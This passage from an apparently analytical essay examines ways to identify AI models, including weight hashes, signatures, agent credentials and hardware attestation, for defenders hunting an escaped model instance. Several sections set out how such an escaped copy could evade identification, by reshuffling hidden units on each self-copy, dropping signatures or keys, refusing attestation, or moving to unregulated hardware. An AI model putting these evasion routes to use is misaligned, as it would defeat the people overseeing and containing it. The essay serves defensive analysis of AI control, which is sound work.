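Fine-tuning costs more because the computer has to process training text. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the insurance company fine-tunes Tansy on 10 million tokens of letters, roughly 7 million words, that comes to

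6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 20 minutes, which would cost $1 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Full fine-tuning often needs several GPUs for their combined memory, but the total computing time is similar. Preparing the data and testing the result would cost the insurer far more than the computation.

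Changing a model's hash takes far fewer than 10 million tokens of training, because changing one weight is enough. A single training step on a few sentences would normally do that and leave the model's behaviour almost the same. Longer training can change the behaviour as much as the model's owner wants.

An adapter loaded at run time doesn't change the base model's hash. If the insurer uses one, a scanner will find the published Tansy on its disk and report an exact match, even though the instances answer like the fine-tuned model. To tell the two apart, a defender has to find the adapter and hash it separately. If the insurer instead merges the adapter into the base weights, the result has a new hash, like any other fine-tune.

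Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture, so the two may have no corresponding tensors to compare. *Ministral 3* describes how Mistral AI cut down a parent model of 24 billion weights to make smaller ones, then trained these to match the parent's predictions on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-weight version scored 76.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the parent's 81.0.

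By the rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-weight student on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations. Running the 24-billion-weight teacher, at two operations per weight per token, takes another 4.8 × 10²². On the same assumptions as before, the total is about 67,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. Distillation can be far cheaper if the student is already capable and only has to learn a narrow skill.

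Even distilled models can contain exact copies of parts of their parent model. The Ministral models use a vision encoder (the component that processes images) with 410 million weights, which Mistral AI copied from the parent and kept frozen. The encoder's per-tensor hashes would still match the parent's if the company stored it in the same format. Quantization can also leave a few small tensors unchanged. A defender could search for these identical tensors, but any other model that inherited them would match too.

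### The changes compared

The costs below are for a model of Tansy's size and exclude people's time. The fine-tuning and distillation costs use the assumptions above.

| Change | Cost | Whole-file hash | Per-tensor hashes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit metadata | Seconds | New | Same | Same, unless the edit affects the chat template or similar settings |
| Split files differently | Time to copy the model | New | Same | Same |
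| Convert format, same number type | Minutes | New | Same if the converter keeps the layout | Same |
| Change number type | Minutes | New | New for converted tensors | Same up to rounding |
| Reorder hidden units | Minutes or less | New | New in the affected layers | Same up to rounding |
| Quantize | Minutes | New | New for quantized tensors | Close to the original, less so with fewer bits |
| Merge | Minutes | New | New for nearly all tensors | Between almost identical and useless |
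| Fine-tune | About $1 for 10 million tokens | New | New, except in frozen layers | Small to large change |
| Distil | About $200,000 for 1 trillion tokens | New | New, except for copied parts | Similar to the teacher, often weaker |
| Load an adapter at run time | The cost of making or downloading the adapter | Same for the base model | Same for the base model | Small to large change |

The effort needed to change a model's hash depends little on how much the model itself changes. A target can change its whole-file hash in seconds, or its per-tensor hashes in minutes, while keeping essentially all its abilities. A weight hash therefore fails the condition that an identifier be hard for the target to shed.

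### Hashing the likely derivatives in advance

Someone who maintains a blocklist might respond by hashing the likely derivatives in advance. This works well for files that are already public. The maintainer can download the popular conversions of Tansy and add their hashes to the list. Many people who run open-weight models use such files unmodified, and if an attacker does the same, the file's hash will match one on the list.

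A hash list can also cover standard conversions that nobody has published yet, if the list-keeper knows how they are made. If there were 23 quantized types, two kinds of processor and ten recent releases of llama.cpp, there would be 460 combinations. At five minutes each, a single computer could process them all in less than two days. The list-keeper should hash the tensors rather than the whole file, because a different folder name in the metadata would change the file's hash.

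The number of combinations would fall if llama.cpp adopted the compiler setting that made the results from Liu and Tsai's two computers match. A developer has proposed this change, but the proposal was still open in September 2026. Liu and Tsai also recommend recording the program's version and build settings in each file, so that a list-keeper would know what to reproduce.

Their results also show where prediction fails. They took the recipe for each tensor from the finished file, which a list-keeper working in advance doesn't have. Calibration data is even harder to predict. For one model, Liu and Tsai reran the calibration with the same weights and text as the publisher. All 186 entries had the right token counts, but none had identical importance values. The values typically differed by only about one part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the new ones changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.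 In another case, they quantized a model in four ways with the publisher's own calibration data and got three different results, none of which matched the published file. Users can also calibrate on any text, including private text that a list-keeper will never see.

A fine-tuned model's hash is unpredictable for the same reason. To compute the hash of the insurer's model in advance, a list-keeper would need the company's letters, the order in which the training program read them, every training setting and a matching computer.

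Reordering can produce too many different files for a list-keeper to hash in advance, even if the list-keeper knows what kind of reordering the target will use. Suppose Tansy has the same layer sizes as the 8-billion-weight Ministral model, and the target will swap two hidden units in one layer. There are about 103 million possible pairs in each layer and 3.5 billion across all 34 layers. Hashing every resulting file at 48 seconds each, the slow rate for an ordinary processor, would take about 5,300 years. Faster hardware and per-tensor hashing would make this feasible, but a second swap raises the number of possibilities to about 6 × 10¹⁸. If the target shuffles a whole layer at random, the chance that a list of a trillion hashes contains the new file's hash is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

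A better way to handle reordering is to put every model into a standard form before hashing it. For example, the defender could sort the hidden units in each layer by their weights, so that all equivalent orders give the same hash. Combined with a standard number type and tensor layout, this would keep several of the easiest changes in the table from altering the hash.

Sorting would not undo every rewrite that preserves a model's function. Theus and colleagues also describe rotations of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, with compensating changes to the weights on either side. Because a rotation can be by any angle, the computer has to round the rotated weights. Even if the defender rotates them back, the last digits may differ, and any difference changes the cryptographic hash. Quantization and fine-tuning also change the weights' values, so sorting cannot restore the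 originals. Tests of whether one model descends from another, such as the one in *Training Leaves Traces*, can tolerate reordering, fine-tuning, merging and quantization, but they measure how closely two models are related, not whether they match exactly.

The target can also change its hash after a defender has listed it. If an escaped copy of Tansy shuffles its hidden units each time it copies itself, every machine it reaches will hold a file with a different hash. A defender who captures one of those files and lists its hash has identified only that file and any exact copies of it.

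## Provenance signatures and agent credentials

A weight hash identifies a sequence of bytes but not who produced them. A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a secret key, so anyone can check who vouched for a file. Signatures don't stop anyone from changing a model's hash, but they let a defender target the party behind the model instead of the hash.

### How a digital signature works

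The signer first generates a key pair, two mathematically related values, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Making a signature requires the private key, but anyone can check one with the public key.

To sign a model, a program hashes its manifest (the list of file hashes) and combines the result with the private key. RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, does this with powers and remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 55, and the private key is 27. If the manifest's hash is 9, the signer raises 9 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. That remainder is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 4 to get 64, dividing by 55 and confirming that the remainder is 9:

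9²⁷ mod 55 = 4, and 4³ mod 55 = 9.

If someone alters a model file, the manifest's hash changes and the signature no longer matches. A forger would need the private key to make a new signature. With an RSA modulus as small as 55, anyone can work out that key from the factors, 5 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the traditional check on a signed model, in which the verifier uses the public key to recover a hash from the signature and compares it with the manifest's hash. The verifier must then hash the model files on disk and compare the results with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper that the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, describes a scheme in which the signature is valid only if every file matches.

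### Certificates and revocation

A public key is only a number, so a verifier needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement in which a certificate authority, an organisation that the verifier trusts, links a public key to a name. Developers can sign their own certificates, but they can put any name in them. A self-signed certificate is therefore useful only to a verifier who got it from a reliable source.

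If a thief copies a private key, its owner can revoke it by publishing a notice that verifiers should stop accepting it. The owner's earlier signatures use the same key, so verifiers need trustworthy dates to tell them apart from the thief's. Revocation has no effect on a computer that loads a model without verifying it.

### How developers sign models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application, or uses it to build another model. The foundation published the tool's signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), as a specification that June. According to Maruseac and colleagues, the tool accepts bare keys, self-signed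 certificates, certificates from a company's own authority, and signatures made through Sigstore. A later version, OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, can also use keys stored in a hardware device.

OMS uses a detached signature, which is stored in a separate file from the model. CoSAI prefers this because storing signatures inside models would require adapting every model format.

With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, developers don't have to protect a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training program first proves its own or its developer's identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a public key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log, so people can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

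A company can watch Sigstore's log for signatures made in its name, for example by a rogue employee releasing a model as the company's own. A defender could watch it for new releases from a hostile publisher, but only if that publisher used Sigstore and kept the same identity.

### How common signing is

CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has had an OMS signature, and that NVIDIA signs each version of a model separately. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically when they are uploaded, with no extra work for developers. A signature made at upload covers the files as they reached the hub, so it would not reveal tampering between the end of training and the upload. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

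On Hugging Face, developers sign commits, the recorded changes to a model's files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) points out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate, so a signature shows who made one change but doesn't cover the whole model. Of the signatures the paper assessed, 20.2% were sound on Hugging Face, compared with 50.2% on PyPI (Python software), 68.5% on Maven (Java software) and 100% on Docker Hub, which has a dedicated signing tool.

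Whether people signed packages depended mostly on the registry's policy. Maven requires signatures, and nearly every package there has one, while signing on PyPI declined after the registry de-emphasized it. News of major cyberattacks had no measurable effect on signing rates. If model developers behave the same way, signing will become common when hubs require it or do it automatically. The study predates OMS by more than a year, so it cannot show how many models have OMS signatures in 2026.

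### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. If Tansy's developer signs the published files and the university's copy passes the check, nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them. This holds even if the university got its copy from a stranger.

Checking a signature does not show whether the model is safe. CoSAI states that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can sign further claims along with the hashes, such as which data was used in training or how the model scored on a test. The signature shows who made each claim and makes any later edit detectable, but the claim may be false. CoSAI advises recipients to decide whose claims they trust before checking a signature, and to trust a signer less after a false claim.

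A developer's signature also doesn't cover other people's versions of the model. CoSAI recommends a new signature each time someone retrains, fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model. Tansy's developer could not have signed the volunteer's four-bit file in advance, partly because the same conversion can produce different bytes on different computers, as Liu and Tsai found. The volunteer can sign the file with her own key. Recipients will then know that she vouched for it, but they will have only her word that it came from Tansy.

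CoSAI also describes chained signatures, in which the signature on a derived model refers to the signed model it was made from. An investigator could follow such a chain from the insurance company's fine-tuned model back to Tansy. But the insurer creates the link, and anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave it out.

### Targeting a signature or a signing key

Suppose a defender tries to find the escaped "Swift Assistant" instance by its Tansy developer signature. The instance can copy its weights to new machines and leave the signature file behind, since the weights run equally well without it. The defender learns nothing from the missing file, because many harmless models have no signature either. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that when a key is missing, an outside auditor cannot tell whether the signer never created it, failed to publish it, or put it somewhere the auditor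 did not look. The auditor also could not distinguish these cases from deliberate removal.

A failed check is also weak evidence of hostility. About four in five of the Hugging Face signatures in the study were unsound, and ordinary mistakes such as lost, expired or unpublished keys can explain this. A defender who treated every bad signature as a sign of tampering would mostly be investigating developers' mistakes.

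If the signature file is missing, the defender can download the published one. The hashes of unaltered escaped copies will match those in the signed manifest. But this is only a weight-hash check, so any edit that changes a hash will defeat it. The signature also shows who supplied the hashes. If someone steals a developer's unreleased weights, the developer can sign a list of the weights' hashes. Defenders would then know that the list came from the developer and not from someone trying to get a rival's model deleted.

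A defender could target everything signed by one key, or by one identity in Sigstore's log, without listing each model file. This would suit a publisher whose models are all hostile, but few publishers are like that. If one model in NVIDIA's catalogue turned out to be dangerous, a rule targeting NVIDIA's signature would also affect the company's other signed models and everyone using them.

Hostile publishers can also change keys. Generating a key pair takes a moment on an ordinary computer, and OMS accepts bare keys that no authority has checked. A new key has no reputation, which is a drawback for a company that wants people to trust its models, but much less of one for an escaped model that nobody has chosen to install.

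Anyone who has a model's files can sign them, even if they had no part in making it. If a defender blocklists a criminal group's key, the group can sign the published Tansy with that key and post the signature online. If the defender then acts against every model signed with that key, they will strike the university and the hosting company. To avoid this, the defender needs to know who made a model, but a signature shows only who vouched for it.

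A thief with the Tansy developer's private key can do the reverse and sign a harmful model as the developer's own. The model would pass an allowlist based on that key, and investigators might blame the wrong company. CoSAI cites the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but those attackers did not need to steal a key. They altered the company's software before the company signed it, so customers received malicious updates with valid signatures.

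A stolen Sigstore key is of little use because its certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Someone who takes over the developer's login account could still request a new certificate and sign a model with it. The public log would record that signature, so the developer could discover the fraud, though perhaps not before others had installed the model.

### Credentials for individual agents

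An AI agent is a running instance that plans and carries out actions with tools such as a browser or a trading account. An agent credential is a signed statement that links an agent's public key to facts about it, such as who owns it or what it may do. Anyone can copy a model's signature along with its files, but using an agent's credential requires the agent's private key. To test an agent, a verifier sends it a fresh message to sign and checks the signature against the agent's registered public key.

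*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for agents that handle money. Each agent's record contains fixed facts about its model, including a weight hash; measurements of its behaviour; a key; and a link to the human who owns it. The system names each agent with a decentralized identifier, a value derived from the agent's public key without a central registrar.

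The paper defines an identifier as an attribute i that has a value for every agent and satisfies

i(x₁) ≠ i(x₂) for any two different agents x₁ and x₂.

A model hash fails this test because agents from the same release share it. Ramil and colleagues therefore class it as a "partial identifier", which can pick out a group of agents but not a single member. If the insurance company registered each of its forty instances, they would all share one model hash, but each would have its own key. A key could also single out the "Swift Assistant" instance with the browser, which no weight hash can do.

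The key doesn't show which model the agent is running. An agent can have a valid key without registering a model hash. Even if it registers one, verifiers cannot check the hash against the running weights, because the system keeps the weights private. Instead, the system monitors the agent's behaviour for changes. In the paper's worked example, an agent's usual response time is 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the time differs from 200 by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm but 230 does not. An operator can therefore swap the model undetected if the replacement stays within the limits on every measurement.

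Agents can also abandon their credentials. Ramil and colleagues assume that adversaries can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost. They propose registration fees to make mass registration expensive, but a target needs only one new identity to escape a blocklist.

Revoking a credential can still stop a single agent precisely. In the example, Alice allows her agent to trade up to $50,000 at a time for 30 days. The system keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers extend one block at a time, and holds each large trade for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. Alice revokes the agent's permission five blocks after it submits a $50,000 trade. The revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it is in force about 25 blocks after the trade was submitted, and the trade fails when the hold ends at block 64.

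Revoking the credential of Alice's agent stops it from trading, while other agents with the same weights can continue. This depends on the trading system refusing any action without a valid credential. Alice's agent is still running after the revocation and can still act on any system that doesn't require a credential.

### Weights computed from a private key

A proposal from August 2026 removes the gap between an agent's key and its model. In Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, the agent's private key determines its weights:

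W = HKDF(sk, tag).

Here, W is the full set of weights, sk is the private key, and tag is a fixed label. HKDF is a standard function that expands a short secret into a longer string of random-looking bytes. The same key always gives the same weights, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the weights to the key.

When the agent registers, a public blockchain stores a hash of its weights. For every later step, the agent must supply its signature and a cryptographic proof that it computed the step with weights matching that hash. Suzuki tried substituting different weights, and the blockchain program rejected the step. When two versions of the next step arrived together, the program accepted one and rejected the other, so the agent had a single recorded history. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network, with two restarts and no rejected steps.

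The network has only 416 weights and is not trained. The key determines the weights, so fine-tuning would break the connection between them, and an operator who wanted particular behaviour could only try one key after another. A language model whose weights came from a key instead of training would output gibberish. For language-based agents, Suzuki suggests signing the record of prompts and memories instead, so that an agent could keep its identity even when its operator replaced the underlying model.

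An agent that switches to a new key gets different weights and a new identity, and loses its recorded history. This might deter an agent that depends on its reputation or funds. But the networks in this design are untrained and about equally useful, so a target loses no learned abilities by switching. Anyone who steals the key gains full control of the agent, and the owner cannot recover it. The thief can also run the same weights privately without submitting any steps to the blockchain.

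Suzuki says the guarantee "certifies provenance, not benignity". The table compares model signatures and the two agent schemes on the five conditions for aiming well.

| Condition | Model signature | Agent credential | Weights computed from a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target carries it | Only if its files are unaltered | Only while it uses the key | Yes, for steps on the blockchain |
| Nothing else carries it | No: every exact copy matches | Yes, unless someone copies the key | Yes, unless someone copies the key |
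| The defender can read it without the target's help | Yes, with access to the files | No: the agent must sign a message, though past signed actions may be public | Only for steps already on the blockchain |
| Shedding it is costly | No | Only if the agent needs its permissions or reputation | Only if the agent needs its history or funds |
| It goes together with hostility | No | No | No |

### When the signed party wants to be recognised

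Most of these weaknesses matter far less when the signed party wants to be recognised. An honest developer keeps the signature with the model, protects the key and reports any theft of it. Impersonating that developer requires forging a signature or stealing the key, which is harder than evading a blocklist by leaving a signature out. An allowlist based on a developer's key also covers the developer's later models, while a list of hashes needs new entries for every release.

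However, an allowlist of model signatures would protect the escaped "Swift Assistant" instance if it copied the published Tansy files unaltered, because those files match the developer's signature wherever they run. Agent credentials would be better for separating approved instances from escaped ones with the same weights, if the private keys are stored where the instances cannot read them. A copy on another machine could not then sign a fresh message.

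With such credentials, the hosting company could prove that it owned its remaining instances, and a hunter/killer AI could leave them alone. The student and the university would not be protected unless they had also registered their copies. If the hunter treated every unregistered copy as hostile, it would delete theirs along with the escaped ones.

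## Hardware attestation and its need for the target's cooperation

An agent's credential shows which key the agent holds but not which weights it runs. Hardware attestation can cover the weights too, because the evidence comes from a chip that the operator cannot easily tamper with. An outsider can therefore learn a model's hash without access to its files. However, the machine has to answer the outsider's request, and a hostile operator can stop it from answering.

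### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a computer gives evidence of what software it is running to another computer. The software can't be trusted to report on itself, because malicious software can send the same answer as healthy software. *Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2008) compares relying on such an answer to asking a suspected scam artist whether he is honest. The evidence therefore has to come from a part of the machine that the software cannot change.

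Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the general procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. If the company behind "Swift Assistant" wanted to show a customer that it was running the published Tansy, the steps would be:

1. **Root key.** At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
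2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before running it, and the operating system can do the same for the programs it runs. Each hash is called a measurement.
3. **Challenge.** The customer sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. **Report.** The chip signs the nonce together with the measurements.
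5. **Comparison.** A verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of the software it expects.

Each component has to measure the next one before starting it. A malicious bootloader could record a false hash for the operating system, but the read-only code will already have recorded the bootloader's own hash, which won't match its reference value.

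Many machines keep measurements in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. To record a component c, the hardware replaces the register's current value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ H(c)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of its own arrival.

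The nonce stops the company from reusing an old report, but it proves only the time at which the chip signed the report. Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements may be much older. For example, a report signed today can contain a hash taken when the machine started last month.

### Identifying the device, the software and the weights

The manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine. If each chip has its own key, a verifier can also recognise an individual machine. Some schemes prevent this to protect privacy and prove only that the machine belongs to a large group.

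Cloud companies identify software using trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's system software. Running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing. Of the main types, Intel's SGX hashes a single program as it loads, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and hash its memory at launch (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

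These launch measurements leave out files that the virtual machine opens later. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can log the hash of each such file and protect the log with a register like the one above. A verifier can then reject any machine whose log contains a hash on a blocklist. Imamura mentions using this to detect known malware and vulnerable software versions, and a list of model hashes would work the same way.

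The software that runs a model can also measure the weights. Imamura describes an open-source server program that runs inside a protected virtual machine, hashes the weights as it loads them, and adds the hash to the chip's report. A verifier can trust this hash because anyone can read the server's code, and the other measurements show that the machine is running that code. Large models also need a GPU with its own protected mode, such as one from Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin generations. Otherwise, an operator could change the weights after they reached the GPU.

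A customer of "Swift Assistant" could compute Tansy's reference hash from the published files. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the reference hash. A match then shows that the machine has loaded whatever the developer hashed, so Imamura proposes attesting test results along with the hash.

Attestation could also protect unreleased weights from theft. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that stores an encrypted model on customers' devices and releases the decryption key only to a device that attests successfully, so a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot run it. This method does not help with Tansy, because anyone can download its weights unencrypted.

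### Auditing fine-tuning and inference

Many large models do not fit in the protected memory of one TEE. Companies split them across several GPUs or machines, and not all AI chips have a protected mode. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore built AFTUNE (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026), which runs the model on ordinary hardware and uses a TEE only to check samples of the work afterwards.

Suppose the insurance company pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a closed model on its letters. The provider first publishes a hash of the base model. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers over three training steps. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the insurance company.

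The insurer later picks some blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side checks the stored numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation for those blocks, and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The insurer learns whether the blocks passed but never sees the weights. A similar check, without the training steps, covers the fine-tuned model's answers.

If the provider cheated in a fraction p of the blocks and the insurer checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one false block is roughly

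1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the provider cheats in 1% of the blocks, an audit of 300 blocks has a 95% chance of detecting it. That chance falls below 4% if the provider cheats in only one block out of 8,000.

AFTUNE can provide evidence that a fine-tuned model came from a particular base model by training on particular data, which a weight hash cannot do. This would be very useful to a defender who wants to find everything descended from Tansy. But the provider has to record the blocks during training, keep the records and give a TEE access to the weights. Someone fine-tuning an escaped copy of Tansy would have no reason to do any of this.

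### What the measurements miss

Most measurements describe software as it loads. Coker and colleagues argue that attestation should reflect the running system, and that simple hashing cannot do this because a program's state changes as it runs. They recommend tools that inspect the live system on request. They also suggest repeating attestation often, since a verifier might have grounds to trust a system for 15 minutes afterward but not for a whole day.

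Before its escape, the "Swift Assistant" instance with the browser would have produced the same measurements as the host's other instances, even if a customer had just told it to break into a bank. A server program could also hash an instance's standing instructions, but nobody could prepare reference values for every email and web page the instance might later read.

Adapters also go unmeasured unless the server hashes them separately. Even then, a verifier could not determine from the hash what an unfamiliar adapter does.

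Some systems do check weights again during use. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a design for models that run on people's own devices. Each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, the system copies a few randomly chosen layers into a TEE and checks them for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights. Suppose a model has 34 layers, an attacker has replaced one, and each round checks two. If the check always recognises the replaced layer, the chance of missing it for 50 rounds is

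(32/34)⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

This would catch an operator who loads approved weights, passes the start-up check and then swaps them. It would not detect harmful instructions.

### Reliance on the manufacturer's keys

A verifier accepts a report because the manufacturer has vouched for the key that signed it. Anyone who obtains such a key can sign a report containing any measurements they like. *FlashProve-Next* objects to attestation partly because customers must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead of the model's provider.

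Researchers with physical access to current hardware have extracted signing keys from it. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* publicised the work in October 2025.

This matters most when a hostile operator owns the machine. A criminal group with its own servers can work on them undisturbed, but an escaped model on a rented cloud machine would need human help to touch the hardware. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host machines whose reports others will rely on. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier may want to trust only particular devices in secure premises, rather than every device a manufacturer has made. Manufacturers can also revoke vulnerable firmware versions, after which verifiers reject reports from machines that still use them.

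### Why a missing answer proves little

A hostile operator can avoid identification without forging anything, by ignoring the challenge, turning attestation off, or running the model on hardware that cannot attest. *FlashProve-Next* notes that GPU attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which run large models. The volunteer's four-bit Tansy runs on an ordinary laptop.

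Honest operators may also refuse to attest. Coker and colleagues hold as a design principle that a machine or its owner should control which measurements go to whom. A full report can reveal private information or a security hole that the owner has not yet fixed. Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a device has weak firmware helps attackers target it.

If a challenged machine returns a valid report whose measurements are on an allowlist, the defender knows that it loaded approved software. A valid report with a blocklisted hash would identify a target with near certainty, but the defender would receive one only if the operator was careless, did not know about the blocklist, or had no choice about answering. If a machine doesn't reply, the defender still doesn't know what software it loaded.

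Many organisations can safely treat unknown machines as untrusted. A bank might refuse to do business with a computer that does not attest, and if the computer turns out to be harmless, its owner has lost only a transaction. But Vermeer's hunter/killer AI eradicates its target, so mistaking a harmless unknown machine for a target would destroy somebody's work.

### Identification friend or foe

Air forces have faced the same problem since the Second World War. Radar can detect an aircraft long before anyone can see whose it is, so military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, radios that reply automatically to coded queries.

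*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of a 1993 report for the US Congress, describes the Mark XII system that US forces used at the time. In its encrypted mode, a ship or aircraft sends a coded query, and the target's transponder replies only if the code is valid. Like the nonce in attestation, a changing code makes it harder for an enemy to reuse a recorded reply.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) explains that a reply from a reliable system is positive evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is not positive evidence of an enemy. A silent aircraft could be neutral, or it could be friendly with a transponder that is broken or switched off. Several pilots told the Office that during the Vietnam War they switched off their transponders when entering enemy airspace because they feared a reply would reveal their position.

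IFF therefore sorts aircraft into friends and unknowns, and air forces need other evidence to find the enemies among the unknowns. They might track an aircraft from an enemy airfield, or recognise its engine by how the fan blades reflect radar. During the Cold War, the type of weapon was often enough to identify an enemy, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different equipment. But by the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France. Similarly, a weight hash cannot distinguish an escaped model from a university's copy with the same weights.

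How forces treat an unknown aircraft depends largely on what they stand to lose. One attacker can cripple an aircraft carrier, so during hostilities the US Navy assumes an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can prove otherwise. Fighters defending a large area assume an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because other defences behind them can still stop it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes the stricter rule as the general practice, under which an aircraft that fails to prove itself friendly will almost certainly be attacked. Commanders choose the stricter rule for fear of missing an attacker, but under either rule, failure to reply is equally weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

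On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter returning to its carrier over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to The Washington Times (2025), the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had malfunctioned, and operators who had just come on shift did not know about the fault. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, but that missile deactivated before impact. Marine Corps Times' *Five Minutes of Chaos* (2025) adds that the strike group had left repeated IFF faults essentially unaddressed for weeks.

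The malfunction was only one of the causes. Investigators found several other signs that the aircraft were friendly, and the Navy, in a statement quoted by Janes, blamed poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion in the strike group. Still, the case shows that a fault in the defender's own equipment can make a friendly aircraft look unknown. Attestation can fail in a similar way, because a machine may answer correctly while the verifier is unreachable.

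### If attestation were compulsory

A missing answer would be stronger grounds for suspicion if nearly every harmless machine attested. A law might require all data centres, or all AI chips above a certain power, to answer an authority's challenges. Refusing would then be illegal, and if almost everyone else complied, it would also be good reason to suspect the operator.

Air defence offers a precedent. Commanders sometimes close a strip of airspace to their own aircraft so that missile crews can treat anything inside it as hostile without having to identify it.

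The strength of this argument depends on how many honest machines fail to answer. For example, suppose there are a million machines, of which 100 run a hostile model and never respond:

| Honest machines that answer | Honest machines that do not | Chance that a silent machine is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 699,930 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 99% | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

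Even at 99% compliance, a defender who destroyed every silent machine would destroy about 100 harmless ones for each hostile one. Reaching 99.99% would require compatible hardware almost everywhere, very few breakdowns, and verifiers that rarely go offline. The US military struggled with a far smaller task. It had about 25,000 Mark XII sets in use and forecast a need for at least 17,000 of a successor, the Mark XV. It cancelled the project in 1990, partly because of the cost, which would also have prevented it from fitting the new system to every vehicle.

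Friendly forces also break rules by accident. During the Gulf War, friendly aircraft repeatedly entered US Army air defence areas they were supposed to avoid. None was shot down from the ground, because the Patriot missile crews had standing orders not to fire at aircraft.

The authority would also have to know which machines exist, since it cannot notice a missing answer from a computer it has never challenged. A timer built into the chip could avoid this problem. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device in a known good state unless it regularly receives fresh proof of the device's health. They propose it as a defense against malware that blocks updates by preventing a reboot. An AI chip with a similar timer could stop running unapproved models without anyone having to find the chip. But a network failure could also stop machines running approved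 models, and chips already sold without the timer would keep working.

The law would have to specify what counts as an acceptable answer. If any genuine report were enough, a hostile operator could attest and continue operating. If the report had to contain an approved weight hash, the insurer would have to register its fine-tuned Tansy before using it, and every student who made a new conversion would have to register that too. The authority would also need to be sure that each answer came from the machine it had challenged, not from a compliant machine elsewhere, and that operators could not extract the signing keys.

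Finally, the target must be unable to run anywhere else. This condition is most likely to hold for models so large that they need a data centre full of recent chips. It fails for a model like Tansy, which an operator can move to a laptop, an older server or a country that has no such law.

If all this held, refusing to attest would show that an operator was probably breaking the law. It would not show which model the machine was running or what the model was doing, so an inspection or a temporary disconnection would be easier to justify than deletion. A hostile instance of an approved model would pass attestation, since its report would match the allowlist.

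## Capabilities locked to one known target

A defender using hashes, signatures or attestation reads an identifier and then decides whether to act. A designer could instead build the identifier into a harmful program, so that the program cannot do anything until it finds its target. Security companies have analysed two programs, Stuxnet and Gauss, whose makers appear to have tried this.

### Environmental key generation

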